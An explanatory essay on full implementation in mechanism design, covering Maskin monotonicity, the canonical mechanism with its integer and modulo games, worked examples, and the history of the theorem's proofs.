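# Integer games and canonical mechanisms in full implementation

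## What problem are these mechanisms meant to solve?

Implementation theory is the branch of economics that studies how to design rules for collective decisions when the participants have information the designer lacks. The designer might be a government choosing which public goods to pay for, or an auctioneer who wants an asset to go to the buyer with the most use for it. The designer knows which outcome would be right in each circumstance but doesn't know which circumstance holds. The participants do know, but they may lie to get an outcome they prefer. Full implementation is a demanding version of the task because it requires rules under which every equilibrium (roughly, every stable pattern of behaviour) gives the right outcome. The classic general solution is the canonical mechanism, an all-purpose set of rules that economists built to prove theorems. Its most disputed component is the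 integer game, in which whoever announces the highest whole number chooses the outcome.

The problem goes back to Leonid Hurwicz. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), Eric Maskin describes Hurwicz watching with frustration as the two sides in the 1930s argued over whether central planning could match the market without defining terms such as "decentralization". Hurwicz supplied definitions in papers of 1960 and 1972, including a general notion of a mechanism. In 1977 Theodore Groves and John Ledyard showed that, for a class of economies, some rules make every equilibrium outcome efficient. Maskin circulated a general treatment the same year and published it as *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* in 1999.

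### States, rules and mechanisms

The *state* is the set of facts the designer does not know, which here are the participants' preferences. A *social choice rule* lists the outcomes the designer wants in each state, and a *social choice function* is a rule that names exactly one per state. A *mechanism* consists of the messages each participant can send and a rule that turns the messages sent into an outcome. Ballots and sealed-bid auctions are examples. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, write F(θ) for the outcomes the designer wants in state θ, and h(m) for the outcome when the participants simultaneously send the list of messages m.

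The classic theory also assumes *complete information*, meaning that the state is common knowledge among the participants (each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on) but unknown to the designer. This is a strong assumption, easier to believe of two firms that have dealt with each other for years than of a national electorate. Recent work still uses it, including Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), *Correlated equilibrium implementation*. Palfrey (1995) points out in *Implementation Theory* that nearly all of this literature also assumes that the designer cannot verify the state even afterwards. The designer therefore cannot deter lying by threatening to punish proven liars.

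A small example shows the difficulty. It has three participants, five possible outcomes (a to e) and two states (s and t). The designer wants outcome a in state s and outcome b in state t. The participants' payoffs are as follows, with higher numbers better.

| Participant and state | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in s | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in t | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 in s | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
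| 2 in t | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 in s and in t | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Only the order of the numbers in each row matters until chance has a hand in choosing the outcome; then their sizes matter too.

Suppose the designer asks participant 1 which state it is and acts on the answer. Participant 1 gets 6 from a and 2 from b in state s, and 3 from a and 2 from b in state t. Since they prefer a in both states, they will say "s" whatever the truth. Participant 2 gets 2 from a and 3 from b in state s, and 2 from a and 6 from b in state t, so they would always say "t". Participant 3 gets 2 from either outcome in either state, so they have no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth.

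### Nash equilibrium and dominance

To say what a mechanism will produce, the designer needs a prediction of behaviour. The usual one is *Nash equilibrium*: a list of messages, one per participant, such that nobody can get an outcome they prefer by changing their own message while the others keep theirs. Write u_i for participant i's payoff, m_i for their message and m_−i for everyone else's. Then m is a Nash equilibrium in state θ if

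u_i(h(m_i, m_−i), θ) ≥ u_i(h(m_i′, m_−i), θ)

for every participant i and every alternative message m_i′. The same mechanism can have different equilibria in different states, because the payoffs differ. The designer relies on exactly that.

An equilibrium is *pure* if each participant sends one definite message. A *mixed strategy* is a lottery over messages, such as tossing a coin to choose between "s" and "t". Maskin and Sjostrom prove the classic theorem for pure equilibria and treat mixed strategies separately.

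Nash equilibrium assumes a lot about people. Maskin (2011), in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, describes it as the only concept consistent with participants both maximising their expected payoffs and correctly forecasting what the others will do. He thinks the concept is easier to justify in mechanism design than elsewhere in economics, since a designer can publish the rules, whereas Ford and General Motors can only guess at the game they are playing against each other. Publishing the rules does less to help participants forecast each other's behaviour, and Banerjee and colleagues note growing theoretical and experimental doubt about whether people can work out equilibria at all.

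*Dominance* offers a weaker assumption. One message dominates another if it never gives the participant a worse outcome, whatever the others send, and sometimes gives a better one. The dominance is strict if the outcome is always better. We can also apply dominance in rounds, removing every dominated message, then every message that has become dominated in the smaller game, and so on until none remain.

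Participants would not need to predict each other's messages if honesty were a *dominant strategy*, meaning a best choice whatever messages the others send. But few rules make honesty a dominant strategy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's economics prize, recounts the best-known negative result, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. When a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and voters may rank them in any order, honesty is a dominant strategy only if one voter is a dictator. Much of implementation theory therefore uses Nash equilibrium instead.

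### Why following the majority is not enough

All three participants in the example know the state, so the designer might ask all of them and believe the majority. The outcome is a if at least two say "s" and b if at least two say "t".

Honesty is then an equilibrium. Say the state is t and everyone reports "t". Participant 1 would rather have a, but switching to "s" still leaves two reports of "t", and the outcome stays at b. Nobody can change anything alone, so nobody has a reason to try. The argument is quite general. Palfrey describes an "agreement mechanism" in which everyone reports the full state and the designer ignores a single dissenter; if there is wider disagreement, some fixed outcome results. With three or more participants, honesty is an equilibrium of this mechanism for any social choice function whatever. (With two it breaks down, because the designer facing two conflicting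 reports cannot tell who is the dissenter. An outcome that both people dislike can rescue it, as a penalty for any mismatch.)

The same arithmetic also sustains false reports. Suppose the state is again t and everyone reports "s". The outcome is a, which is wrong, and participant 2 gets 2 instead of the 6 that the right outcome would give. Participant 2 knows the reports are false, but if participant 2 alone switches to "t", two reports of "s" remain and the outcome is still a. So everyone reporting "s" is an equilibrium in state t. Checking all eight combinations of reports shows which ones are equilibria.

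| Reports of 1, 2 and 3 | Outcome | Who gains by switching alone? |
|---|---|---|
| s, s, s | a | nobody |
| s, t, s | a | nobody |
| s, s, t | a | participant 2 |
| t, s, s | a | participant 2 |
| t, t, t | b | nobody |
| s, t, t | b | nobody |
| t, t, s | b | participant 1 |
| t, s, t | b | participant 1 |

The table is the same in both states because nobody's ranking of a against b depends on the state. Each state has four pure equilibria, two giving a and two giving b. So even if the designer knows that the participants will play an equilibrium, the designer can't infer whether the outcome will be right.

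Ruling out dominated messages does not fix the mechanism. It does eliminate the unanimous lie, because in state t participant 2's report of "s" is dominated by "t", which can never hurt them and helps whenever the other two disagree. But participant 1 is left with "s" and participant 2 with "t", so participant 3's report decides the outcome. Participant 3 is indifferent, so neither of their reports is dominated. The reports s, t, s therefore survive in state t and give the wrong outcome.

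Truth may often be the obvious thing to coordinate on, but in state t participant 1 gets 3 from the lie and 2 from the truth, and so has an incentive to persuade the others to lie. Even participants who prefer the same equilibrium may fail to reach it. Maskin's 2011 paper uses an example from the game theorist Robert Aumann in which two players each get 9 in one equilibrium and 7 in another. A player who aims for the 9 risks getting 0 if the other does not go along, while the cautious choice guarantees at least 7. Each player also gains if the other makes the risky choice, whatever they plan to do themselves, so a player's promise to make that choice gives the other little reason to believe it.

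### Partial and full implementation

Majority reporting achieves *partial implementation*: in every state, at least one equilibrium gives the right outcome. *Full implementation* requires the equilibrium outcomes in every state to be exactly the ones the social choice rule names. With N(θ) for the set of Nash equilibria in state θ, the condition is

h(N(θ)) = F(θ) for every θ.

Palfrey splits full implementation into two requirements. Every outcome the designer wants must arise in some equilibrium, which he calls incentive compatibility, and no equilibrium may give any other outcome, which he calls uniqueness. Uniqueness applies to outcomes, so a mechanism may have many equilibria in a state as long as they all give outcomes the designer wants there. Some authors also use the term weak implementation, which requires every equilibrium outcome to be one the designer wants but allows some of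 the wanted outcomes never to occur. For a social choice function, which names a single outcome per state, weak and full implementation are equivalent as long as an equilibrium exists.

Under complete information and with three or more participants, the agreement mechanism meets the first requirement for any social choice function. *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (2024) calls incentive compatibility "a trivial constraint" in this setting. The remaining problem is to eliminate the bad equilibria.

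Much of mechanism design requires only that some equilibrium produce the desired outcome, not that every equilibrium do so. It relies on the *revelation principle*, which says that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is another mechanism in which participants report their private information and honest reporting is an equilibrium with the same outcomes. In the proof, participants report their information to the designer, who then sends the messages they would have sent in the original equilibrium. This preserves the chosen equilibrium, but the new mechanism may also have bad equilibria that the original lacked.

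Bad equilibria also arise in auctions. The Academy's paper cites work on the double auction, in which a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade if the buyer's is higher. This auction has uncountably many equilibria, ranging from the most efficient that private information permits to ones with no gains from trade. The paper also describes auctions of divisible goods in which bidders share out the supply at a very low price, each bidding aggressively for any quantity below their expected share to deter the others. The auction economist Paul Klemperer has argued that such tacit collusion afflicted real markets, including Britain's electricity market. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that even a rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy can have dishonest Nash equilibria with different outcomes.

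### What a better mechanism needs

In the example, any mechanism that can produce only a and b must have the same equilibria in state s as in state t, because no participant's ranking of those two outcomes changes. Counting the reports differently would therefore not fix majority reporting. To tell the states apart, the designer has to include other possible outcomes, even though they never want those outcomes to occur.

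Maskin's Nobel lecture contains a neat case. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob, and wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Their rankings, from best to worst, are these:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Bob | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and Bob prefers oil to gas in both. If the authority asks them for the state and tosses a coin when they disagree, Alice always says "2", Bob always says "1", and the coin decides every time. Maskin has the authority use a different mechanism, in which Alice picks a row and Bob picks a column:

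| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | oil | coal |
| **Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas, so he does better with Left whatever Alice does. Given Left, Alice chooses between oil and nuclear, and she picks Top to get oil. In state 2, Alice prefers nuclear to oil and gas to coal, so Bottom is her dominant choice. Bob then chooses between nuclear and gas, and he picks Right to get gas. Each state has a single equilibrium, and its outcome is the right one. The authority never ends up with coal or nuclear power, but the mechanism needs both options because their places in the two rankings change with the state.

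In the three-person example, the rankings that change are participant 1's ranking of a against c and participant 2's ranking of b against d. Maskin's two-by-two table is specific to one pair of states and four fuels. A general theorem needs a construction that works for any number of states and outcomes. The canonical mechanism provides one by keeping the idea of a consensus report while giving a lone dissenter limited power to overturn it.

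## How does the canonical mechanism remove bad equilibria?

A false consensus survives majority reporting because no single participant can change the outcome. Under the canonical mechanism one participant can change it, but only to outcomes they would not prefer if the consensus were true. This removes the false consensus only if someone does prefer one of those outcomes in the true state. Maskin showed that every other mechanism needs this condition too.

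### Maskin monotonicity

Suppose an outcome x is right in state θ, and let θ′ be another state. Outcome x *falls* in a participant's ranking if some outcome is no better than x for them in θ but better than x in θ′. *Maskin monotonicity* requires that x still be right in θ′ if it falls in nobody's ranking. If x falls in someone's ranking, the designer may keep or drop it.

For the formal version, Maskin and Sjostrom collect all the outcomes that participant i finds no better than x in state θ into one set, the *lower contour set*:

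L_i(x, θ) = {y : u_i(y, θ) ≤ u_i(x, θ)}.

When x falls in i's ranking, something leaves this set. A social choice rule F is monotonic if, for every outcome x and every pair of states θ and θ′,

x ∈ F(θ) and L_i(x, θ) ⊆ L_i(x, θ′) for every i together imply x ∈ F(θ′).

In its contrapositive form, which is easier to use, the condition requires that if x is right in θ and wrong in θ′, some participant i finds some outcome y no better than x in θ but strictly better in θ′. Palfrey calls i the test agent and y the test alternative. Participant i is a potential *whistle-blower*, who would gain by getting y instead of x if the others claimed that the state is θ when it is really θ′, but not if their claim were true.

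The three-person example has a whistle-blower for each lie. When the state changes from s to t, outcome a falls below c in participant 1's ranking, and when it changes from t to s, outcome b falls below d in participant 2's. The designer's rule is therefore monotonic.

Maskin proved that monotonicity is necessary: no mechanism of any kind can fully implement a rule in Nash equilibrium if the rule violates it. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose some mechanism implements F, and x is right in θ. Then there is a list of messages m that is an equilibrium in θ and gives x. Hold everyone else's messages fixed and consider all the outcomes that participant i could bring about by changing their own. Maskin and Sjostrom call this i's attainable set and write it h(m_−i, M_i), where M_i is the set of messages open to i. Because m is an equilibrium in θ, the attainable set contains nothing that i prefers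 to x in θ. If x falls in nobody's ranking between θ and θ′, it follows that

h(m_−i, M_i) ⊆ L_i(x, θ) ⊆ L_i(x, θ′) for every i.

So nobody can gain by changing their message in θ′ either. The same messages are therefore an equilibrium in θ′ and still give x. Under full implementation, this can happen only if x is right in θ′.

In the Nobel lecture, Maskin works through a variant of the energy example. Alice ranks the fuels gas, oil, coal, nuclear in state 1 and gas, oil, nuclear, coal in state 2. Bob ranks them nuclear, oil, coal, gas in both. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. To get oil in state 1, it needs a mechanism in which some pair of messages gives oil and is an equilibrium in that state. Bob still has no reason to change his message in state 2, because his ranking is the same. Alice would gain only by getting gas, the one fuel she prefers to oil. But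 she also prefers gas to oil in state 1, so if she could get it by changing her message, the pair would not be an equilibrium there. The pair is therefore an equilibrium in state 2 as well, and no mechanism that gives oil in state 1 can remove oil as an equilibrium outcome in state 2.

### No veto power and Maskin's theorem

Monotonicity alone does not guarantee implementation, so Maskin's theorem also assumes *no veto power*. This condition requires an outcome to be among the right ones if all participants, or all but one, rank it first.

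When the outcome is a division of goods, no veto power usually holds automatically. Everyone wants the biggest share for themselves, so no two people have the same favourite outcome, and with three or more participants the situation that the condition covers never arises. It also never arises in the three-person example, where the favourites of participants 1, 2 and 3 are a, d and e in state s, and c, b and e in state t.

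Voting rules can violate the no veto power condition. The Borda count gives each voter's bottom candidate one point, the next one up two, and so on. Suppose there are three voters and four candidates, and two voters rank candidate q first and p second, while the third ranks p first and q last. Then q gets 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 points and p gets 3 + 3 + 4 = 10, so a single voter has blocked the favourite of the other two. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that the Borda count violates the condition whenever there are more candidates than voters and voters may rank the candidates in any strict order.

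The theorem, which is the main result of *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, is this:

If there are at least three participants, every social choice rule that satisfies monotonicity and no veto power can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium.

The proof is constructive. It gives a recipe for a mechanism, called the canonical mechanism, and then checks that the mechanism works. Palfrey is not surprised that a mechanism with such a general purpose looks very abstract.

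### The three rules

The canonical mechanism has several versions, and the one below closely follows Palfrey's. Each participant i simultaneously sends a message with three parts: a state θ_i, an outcome x_i and any non-negative integer z_i. The designer then applies whichever of these rules fits the messages.

1. *Agreement.* Everyone sends the same message (θ, x, 0), and x is right in θ. The outcome is x.
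2. *Lone dissenter.* Everyone except one participant j sends the same message (θ, x, 0), where x is right in θ, and j sends something else. The designer looks up how j would rank the outcomes in θ. If the outcome that j named is no better for j than x in that state, j gets it. Otherwise the outcome is x.
3. *Integer game.* In every other case, whoever announced the highest number gets the outcome they named. If several participants tie for the highest number, the one who comes first in a fixed order wins.

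Participants name an outcome as well as a state because a social choice rule may allow several outcomes in one state, and they have to agree on one. With a social choice function, naming the state would be enough for agreement, though a dissenter would still need a way to request an outcome.

The lone-dissenter rule is the most ingenious part of the mechanism. The designer does not know how j ranks the outcomes, and asking j would not help. So the designer ignores the state j names and uses the ranking that j would have in θ, the state the others report. If the others are telling the truth, j can choose only among outcomes that are no better for j than x. If they are lying, the designer checks j's request against the wrong ranking and may grant j an outcome that j prefers to x. The dissenter does not have to prove that the others are lying, because if y is worse than x for j in θ, j has reason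 to request y only when θ is not the true state.

As in the agreement mechanism, there must be at least three participants so that the designer can tell who the dissenter is.

### Proof that the mechanism works

The first half of the proof shows that every right outcome is an equilibrium outcome. Let θ be the true state and let x be a right outcome in θ. If everyone sends (θ, x, 0), the outcome is x. A participant j who changes their message becomes a lone dissenter and can get only outcomes in L_j(x, θ). Since θ is the true state, nothing in that set is better for j than x. So nobody gains by changing their message, and x is an equilibrium outcome. This argument needs at least three participants, but it does not use monotonicity or the no-veto-power condition.

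For the other half, let θ* be the true state and let m be any equilibrium. We have to show that the outcome of m is right in θ*. There are three cases, one for each rule that may apply to m.

Suppose everyone agrees on (θ, x, 0), where θ may be false. Each participant j could dissent alone and obtain anything in L_j(x, θ) by naming it. Because m is an equilibrium in θ*, nothing in that set is better for j than x in that state, so L_j(x, θ) ⊆ L_j(x, θ*) for every j. Monotonicity then implies that x is right in θ*. A false consensus can therefore be an equilibrium only if its outcome is right.

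Suppose instead that only one participant, j, dissents from the consensus. Any other participant k could trigger the integer game by dissenting too. By naming the highest number, k would win the game and get their favourite outcome. In an equilibrium k can't gain by doing this, so the outcome must already be one of k's favourites. This holds for everyone except j, so by no veto power the outcome is one that the social choice rule selects for the participants' true preferences.

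In the remaining case, m is already in the integer game. Every participant can then get their favourite outcome by naming a higher number, so any equilibrium outcome must be everyone's favourite. By no veto power, the social choice rule permits that outcome.

The lone-dissenter rule mirrors the necessity proof. In any mechanism that works, the outcomes that j can reach from an equilibrium giving x in θ must lie inside L_j(x, θ), because otherwise j would deviate when θ is true. The canonical mechanism lets j reach *all* of L_j(x, θ). This is the largest set of outcomes it can offer a lone dissenter while keeping truth-telling an equilibrium, so it gives the dissenter the best chance of finding a profitable deviation from a unanimous lie.

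For some rules that menu is too long, which is why the theorem requires the condition called no veto power. Maskin and Sjostrom discuss an example with three voters and three candidates, p, q and r. Candidate p is right if a majority prefers p to q, q is right if a majority prefers q to p, and r is also right if all three voters rank it first. This rule is monotonic but violates no veto power, because r can be the favourite of two voters and still be wrong. Suppose voters 2 and 3 report a state in which they prefer p to q and voter 1 ranks the candidates q, p, r. The right outcome in that state is p, but voter 1 dissents and asks for r. The designer grants the request because r is worse than p for voter 1 in the reported state. Now suppose voter 1's true ranking is q, r, p and the other two truly rank r first. Voters 2 and 3 have their favourite, and voter 1 prefers r to p and cannot get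 q, because the designer would refuse it. This is therefore an equilibrium, but r is wrong because voter 1 does not rank it first. Maskin and Sjostrom call r an "awkward outcome" for voter 1, and repair the mechanism by removing it from that voter's menu.

### The example with three participants

In the three-person example, only the messages (s, a, 0) and (t, b, 0) can form a consensus. For each, the lone-dissenter rule gives every participant a menu, which the designer can work out from the payoffs before anyone sends a message.

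| Consensus | Participant 1 can get | Participant 2 can get | Participant 3 can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s, a, 0) | a, b, c, d, e | a, c, e | a, b, c, d |
| (t, b, 0) | b, d, e | a, b, c, d, e | a, b, c, d |

Participant 1 can get any outcome when the others claim s, because no outcome is better for participant 1 in s than a. The same is true of participant 2 when the others claim t.

Now suppose the true state is t and all three participants report (s, a, 0). This lie was an equilibrium under majority reporting. Under the canonical mechanism, participant 1 can dissent by naming c. The designer allows this because in state s participant 1 would get only 3 from c, compared with 6 from a. But in the true state t, participant 1 gets 6 from c and only 3 from a, so participant 1 dissents and the lie is no longer an equilibrium.

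Participant 1 breaks the lie, despite preferring it to the truth, because the mechanism offers participant 1 something better still. Participant 2 loses the most from the lie but cannot break it as a lone dissenter. Participant 2 would like b or d, but the mechanism offers a lone dissenter neither, because participant 2 also prefers both to a in state s. The designer therefore could not infer the state from a request for b.

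The other lie fails in the same way. If the state is s and everyone reports (t, b, 0), participant 2 can ask for d. The designer allows the request because participant 2 would prefer b to d in state t. Participant 2 benefits from asking because, in state s, they get 6 from d instead of 3 from b.

Truthful reporting is an equilibrium in both states because no participant can gain by deviating alone. When the state is s and everyone reports s, participant 1 already gets their favourite outcome. Participant 2 can choose among a, c and e, which are worth 2, 1 and 0 to them, and participant 3 can choose among a, b, c and d, which are worth 2, 2, 0 and 0. When the state is t and everyone reports t, participant 2 already gets their favourite, participant 1 can choose among b, d and e, which are worth 2, 1 and 0, and participant 3's options are worth the same as before.

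The participants could still end up disagreeing. In state t, participant 1's dissent gives outcome c, which is as wrong as a, so the mechanism would fail if this were an equilibrium. The table below starts from the lie and lets one participant at a time make a beneficial change.

| Change | Messages of 1, 2 and 3 | Rule | Outcome | Payoffs in t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | (s, a, 0), (s, a, 0), (s, a, 0) | Agreement | a | 3, 2, 2 |
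| 1 asks for c | (t, c, 0), (s, a, 0), (s, a, 0) | Lone dissenter | c | 6, 1, 0 |
| 3 asks for e, with number 1 | (t, c, 0), (s, a, 0), (t, e, 1) | Integer game | e | 0, 0, 6 |
| 2 asks for b, with number 2 | (t, c, 0), (t, b, 2), (t, e, 1) | Integer game | b | 2, 6, 2 |
| 1 raises their number to 3 | (t, c, 3), (t, b, 2), (t, e, 1) | Integer game | c | 6, 1, 0 |

Participant 3 would then name 4, and so on forever. The participants actually send one message each, all at the same time, rather than taking turns, so the table shows only that none of these lists of messages is an equilibrium. Even the list that gives b, the right outcome, is not an equilibrium, because participants 1 and 3 could each still win by naming a higher number.

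The bad equilibria disappear because the three participants have different favourite outcomes. In the integer game every participant can get any outcome, so an equilibrium there must give all three their favourite. An equilibrium with a lone dissenter must give the other two their favourite. The favourites are c, b and e in state t and a, d and e in state s, so neither kind of equilibrium exists. In each state the only pure equilibrium is for everybody to send the truth and the number 0, whereas majority reporting had four, two of them bad.

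### What the unbounded number does

No participant names a positive number in the equilibrium of this example. The option to name one rules out other lists of messages as equilibria, because somebody always wants to change their message. Whenever the participants disagree in a way that the lone-dissenter rule cannot handle, anyone unhappy with the outcome can name a higher number and choose the outcome instead. There is no highest whole number, so no one can name a number that others cannot beat.

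If the numbers were capped, bad equilibria could survive. Suppose the highest permitted number is 10 and participant 1 wins ties. In state t, let participant 1 ask for c, participant 2 for b and participant 3 for e, all with the number 10. Participant 1 wins, and the outcome is c. Participants 2 and 3 would each like to go higher but cannot, and if either goes lower, participant 1 still wins. So this is an equilibrium, and its outcome is wrong in both states. A different fixed tie-breaking order would only give the same advantage to another participant.

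A finite set of numbers is enough, because the proof requires only that each participant can make themselves the winner, given what the others have sent. In the *modulo game*, which Maskin and Sjostrom use in their proof of the theorem, the participants are numbered 1 to n, and each announces a number from 1 to n. The designer divides the sum of the announced numbers by n, and the remainder determines the winner, with a remainder of 0 standing for participant n.

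Suppose participants 1, 2 and 3 announce 2, 3 and 1. The sum is 6, which leaves no remainder when divided by 3, so participant 3 wins. Participant 1 could have won by announcing 3, which would have made the sum 7 and the remainder 1. Participant 2 could have won by announcing 2, which would have made the sum 5 and the remainder 2. Whatever the others announce, exactly one number makes a given participant the winner. So if the favourites differ, there is again no pure equilibrium, for much the same reason as in rock-paper-scissors. There are equilibria in mixed strategies, but the theorem concerns pure ones.

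In Maskin and Sjostrom's version, the designer ignores the numbers when the participants agree on a state and an outcome. The participants can announce any numbers in the truthful equilibrium, so there are many equilibria, all with the same outcome.

The integer game can have a pure equilibrium. If everyone has the same favourite outcome, they can all ask for it, and no one gains by deviating, whatever numbers they announce. These equilibria do no harm, because no veto power ensures that the social choice rule selects any outcome that everyone ranks first. Outside agreement, the integer game therefore removes only the equilibria in which two or more participants would rather have something else.

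### Shorter messages

The canonical mechanism requires a lot of reporting. Each participant has to report the whole state, which here consists of everybody's preferences. With n participants, each reports n rankings, so the designer receives n² rankings, or 10,000 when there are a hundred participants.

Saijo (1988) showed in *Strategy Space Reduction in Maskin's Theorem* that the theorem still holds when participants report far fewer rankings. The participants are arranged in a circle, and each announces only their own ranking and that of the next person, together with an outcome and a whole number from 1 to n. With a hundred participants, this reduces the number of reported rankings from 10,000 to 200, but with three it falls only from nine to six. The designer receives every ranking twice, once from its owner and once from a neighbour, so a participant who alone misreports a ranking contradicts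 somebody else's report.

Saijo also let participants name any outcome. In the earlier mechanisms of Maskin and Steven Williams, as Saijo describes them, each participant announced everyone's preferences and an outcome that was right for those preferences. Saijo proved the theorem for outcome sets of any size, whereas the proofs by Maskin and Williams had assumed a finite number of outcomes and citizen sovereignty, which means that every outcome is right in some state. The three-person example violates citizen sovereignty because c, d and e are never right, but the whistle-blowers need c and d.

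Others have shortened the messages differently. Maskin and Sjostrom cite a result by Richard McKelvey, who had participants announce lower contour sets instead of whole rankings. This is a natural cut because the lower contour set is the only part of a ranking that the designer uses under the lone-dissenter rule. They also cite Bhaskar Chakravorty, who showed that much less information is enough when the designer wants the outcomes of a competitive market. Neither change affects the logic of the three rules.

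### Who built the mechanism

Maskin found the theorem during a postdoctoral year in Cambridge. He recalls in the autobiographical note *Eric S. Maskin* that he struggled with the problem for most of that year before seeing that monotonicity was the key. His first mechanism was "fairly cumbersome", and the economist Karl Vind suggested a simplification when he discussed the paper at a conference in Paris that summer. Maskin wrote up the results in the autumn, after moving to MIT, and put off publishing the paper because everyone in the field already knew it.

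Maskin's theorem was correct, but the 1977 version did not contain a complete proof that the two conditions are sufficient. Maskin listed three properties that would together guarantee that a mechanism works, then constructed a mechanism that was supposed to have them. *Sufficient conditions for Nash implementation* (Williams, 2001) gives an example in which the constructed mechanism lacks one of these properties and does not implement the rule. The problem arises when the participants can have only some of the conceivable rankings. Williams repairs the construction by extending the social choice rule to additional preferences, including ones that the participants could never have.

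Maskin and Sjostrom credit Williams (1986), Rafael Repullo (1987) and Saijo (1988) with rigorous proofs of Maskin's theorem, and Palfrey adds McKelvey (1989). The order is a little unclear because working papers circulated well before publication. Palfrey and Saijo both cite a 1984 version of Williams's proof, and Saijo (1985), *Strategy Space Reduction in the Maskin–Williams Theorem*, already offered a complete proof of Maskin's original statement, with no limit on the size of the outcome set. In his Nobel lecture, Maskin singles out the argument in Repullo (1987), *A simple proof of Maskin's theorem on Nash implementation*, as "especially elegant".

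It is harder to say who first used the rule that the highest number decides. In Saijo's description, the messages in Maskin's and Williams's mechanisms contain no number. Saijo's 1985 paper includes one, but it runs only from 0 to n − 1. Palfrey presents the rule with unlimited numbers in a proof "based on Repullo 1987", so Repullo's article is a plausible early source, though Palfrey does not say who invented the rule. He says that this part of the mechanism has become known as an integer game, and that the label does not properly apply to the whole mechanism.

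The integer game grew out of efforts to prove Maskin's theorem. Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima, two economists who also work on full implementation, are known for a different mechanism, which uses finite reports and small fines instead of a contest over numbers. Readers sometimes credit them with the integer game by mistake.

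## Which social goals can be reached this way, and which cannot?

Maskin's theorem leaves a gap between its necessary and sufficient conditions. Monotonicity is necessary for full implementation in Nash equilibrium, but some rules that violate no veto power can also be implemented. Around 1990, economists closed this gap by working out exactly which outcomes a mechanism can let a lone dissenter obtain. The exact conditions still exclude many ordinary goals, including most voting rules. In much of the later work, economists try to reach those goals by making stronger assumptions about behaviour than Nash equilibrium requires.

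### What a lone dissenter may have

When the others agree on state θ and outcome x, the canonical mechanism lets a lone dissenter j choose any outcome in the lower contour set L_j(x, θ). In the election with candidates p, q and r, this set was too large, because voter 1 could use a false consensus to get r.

Maskin and Sjostrom define the problem exactly. Let x be right in θ. An outcome c in L_j(x, θ) is *awkward* for j if there is a state θ′ in which

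- j finds nothing in L_j(x, θ) better than c,
- everyone else ranks c first among all outcomes, and
- c is wrong.

Take any mechanism with an equilibrium that gives x in θ, and suppose j could get c by deviating from it. In θ′, the messages that give c would be an equilibrium, because j can reach nothing better and nobody else prefers another outcome. So in any mechanism that implements the goal, j cannot get c by deviating from the equilibrium that gives x, whether or not the mechanism contains an integer game.

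The designer therefore has to remove the awkward outcomes from the menu, which leaves the set C_j(x, θ). A shorter menu gives whistle-blowers fewer ways to object, so the condition on the social choice rule becomes stricter. This stricter condition, *strong monotonicity*, is Maskin monotonicity with C_j in place of L_j. It is necessary for Nash implementation, and it is also sufficient if there are at least three participants and they may rank the outcomes in any strict order.

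In the election, removing r from voter 1's menu leaves only p, so voter 1 cannot change the outcome. The mechanism still works because the objections it needs are still available. Candidate p becomes wrong only if a majority comes to prefer q, so at least one voter must have moved q above p. That voter can ask for q, which is never awkward because if the other two voters rank q first, a majority prefers q to p and q is right.

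When only some rankings are possible, the designer may have to shorten the menu more than once. An outcome that was not j's favourite on the longer menu may become j's favourite on the shorter one, and so become awkward too. Sjöström (1991) gave an algorithm that repeats the removal until no more outcomes need to be removed. It also bars any outcome that everyone ranks first in a state where it is wrong, since no mechanism can safely produce it. For any set of possible preferences, monotonicity with these final menus is necessary for implementation and, with three or more participants, sufficient. John Moore and Rafael Repullo had found an equivalent condition in 1990, but Sjöström's is easier to check.

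Vladimir Danilov (1992) instead specified which outcomes to keep on the menu. An outcome c stays if the rule selects c in some state where everything that j likes no better than c is already on the menu. When all strict rankings are possible, Danilov's condition is equivalent to strong monotonicity.

Some rules violate the no-veto-power condition without creating any awkward outcomes. Suppose the right outcomes are those that everyone likes at least as much as the status quo. One person can then block an outcome that everyone else ranks first. But the status quo is on every dissenter's menu, so a dissenter's favourite from the menu must be at least as good for them as the status quo. If everyone else ranks that favourite first, it is right and therefore not awkward. Hervé Moulin (1983) proved similarly that monotonicity alone is enough for voting rules that treat all candidates alike, provided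 there are at least three voters who may have any strict ranking. His result does not cover the election above because its rule treats r differently from p and q.

### Two participants

If two people report different states, the designer cannot tell which of them is the dissenter, and so does not know whose menu to use. Suppose x is right in θ and y is right in θ′, and each arises from its own pair of equilibrium messages. Let z be the outcome when participant 1 sends the message meant for θ and participant 2 sends the one meant for θ′. If the true state is θ′, participant 1 has deviated. If it is θ, participant 2 has. Neither should gain, so z must satisfy

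u_1(z, θ′) ≤ u_1(y, θ′) and u_2(z, θ) ≤ u_2(x, θ).

The energy authority's table for Alice and Bob meets this requirement. Coal results when Alice acts as if the state were 1 and Bob as if it were 2. Alice likes coal less than gas in state 2, and Bob likes it less than oil in state 1. Nuclear power has the same role when Alice acts as if the state were 2 and Bob as if it were 1.

A suitable z is easy to find when there are goods to divide, because the designer can leave both people with nothing. Maskin and Sjostrom show that in a standard two-person exchange economy a designer can implement any monotonic rule that never gives either person an empty bundle.

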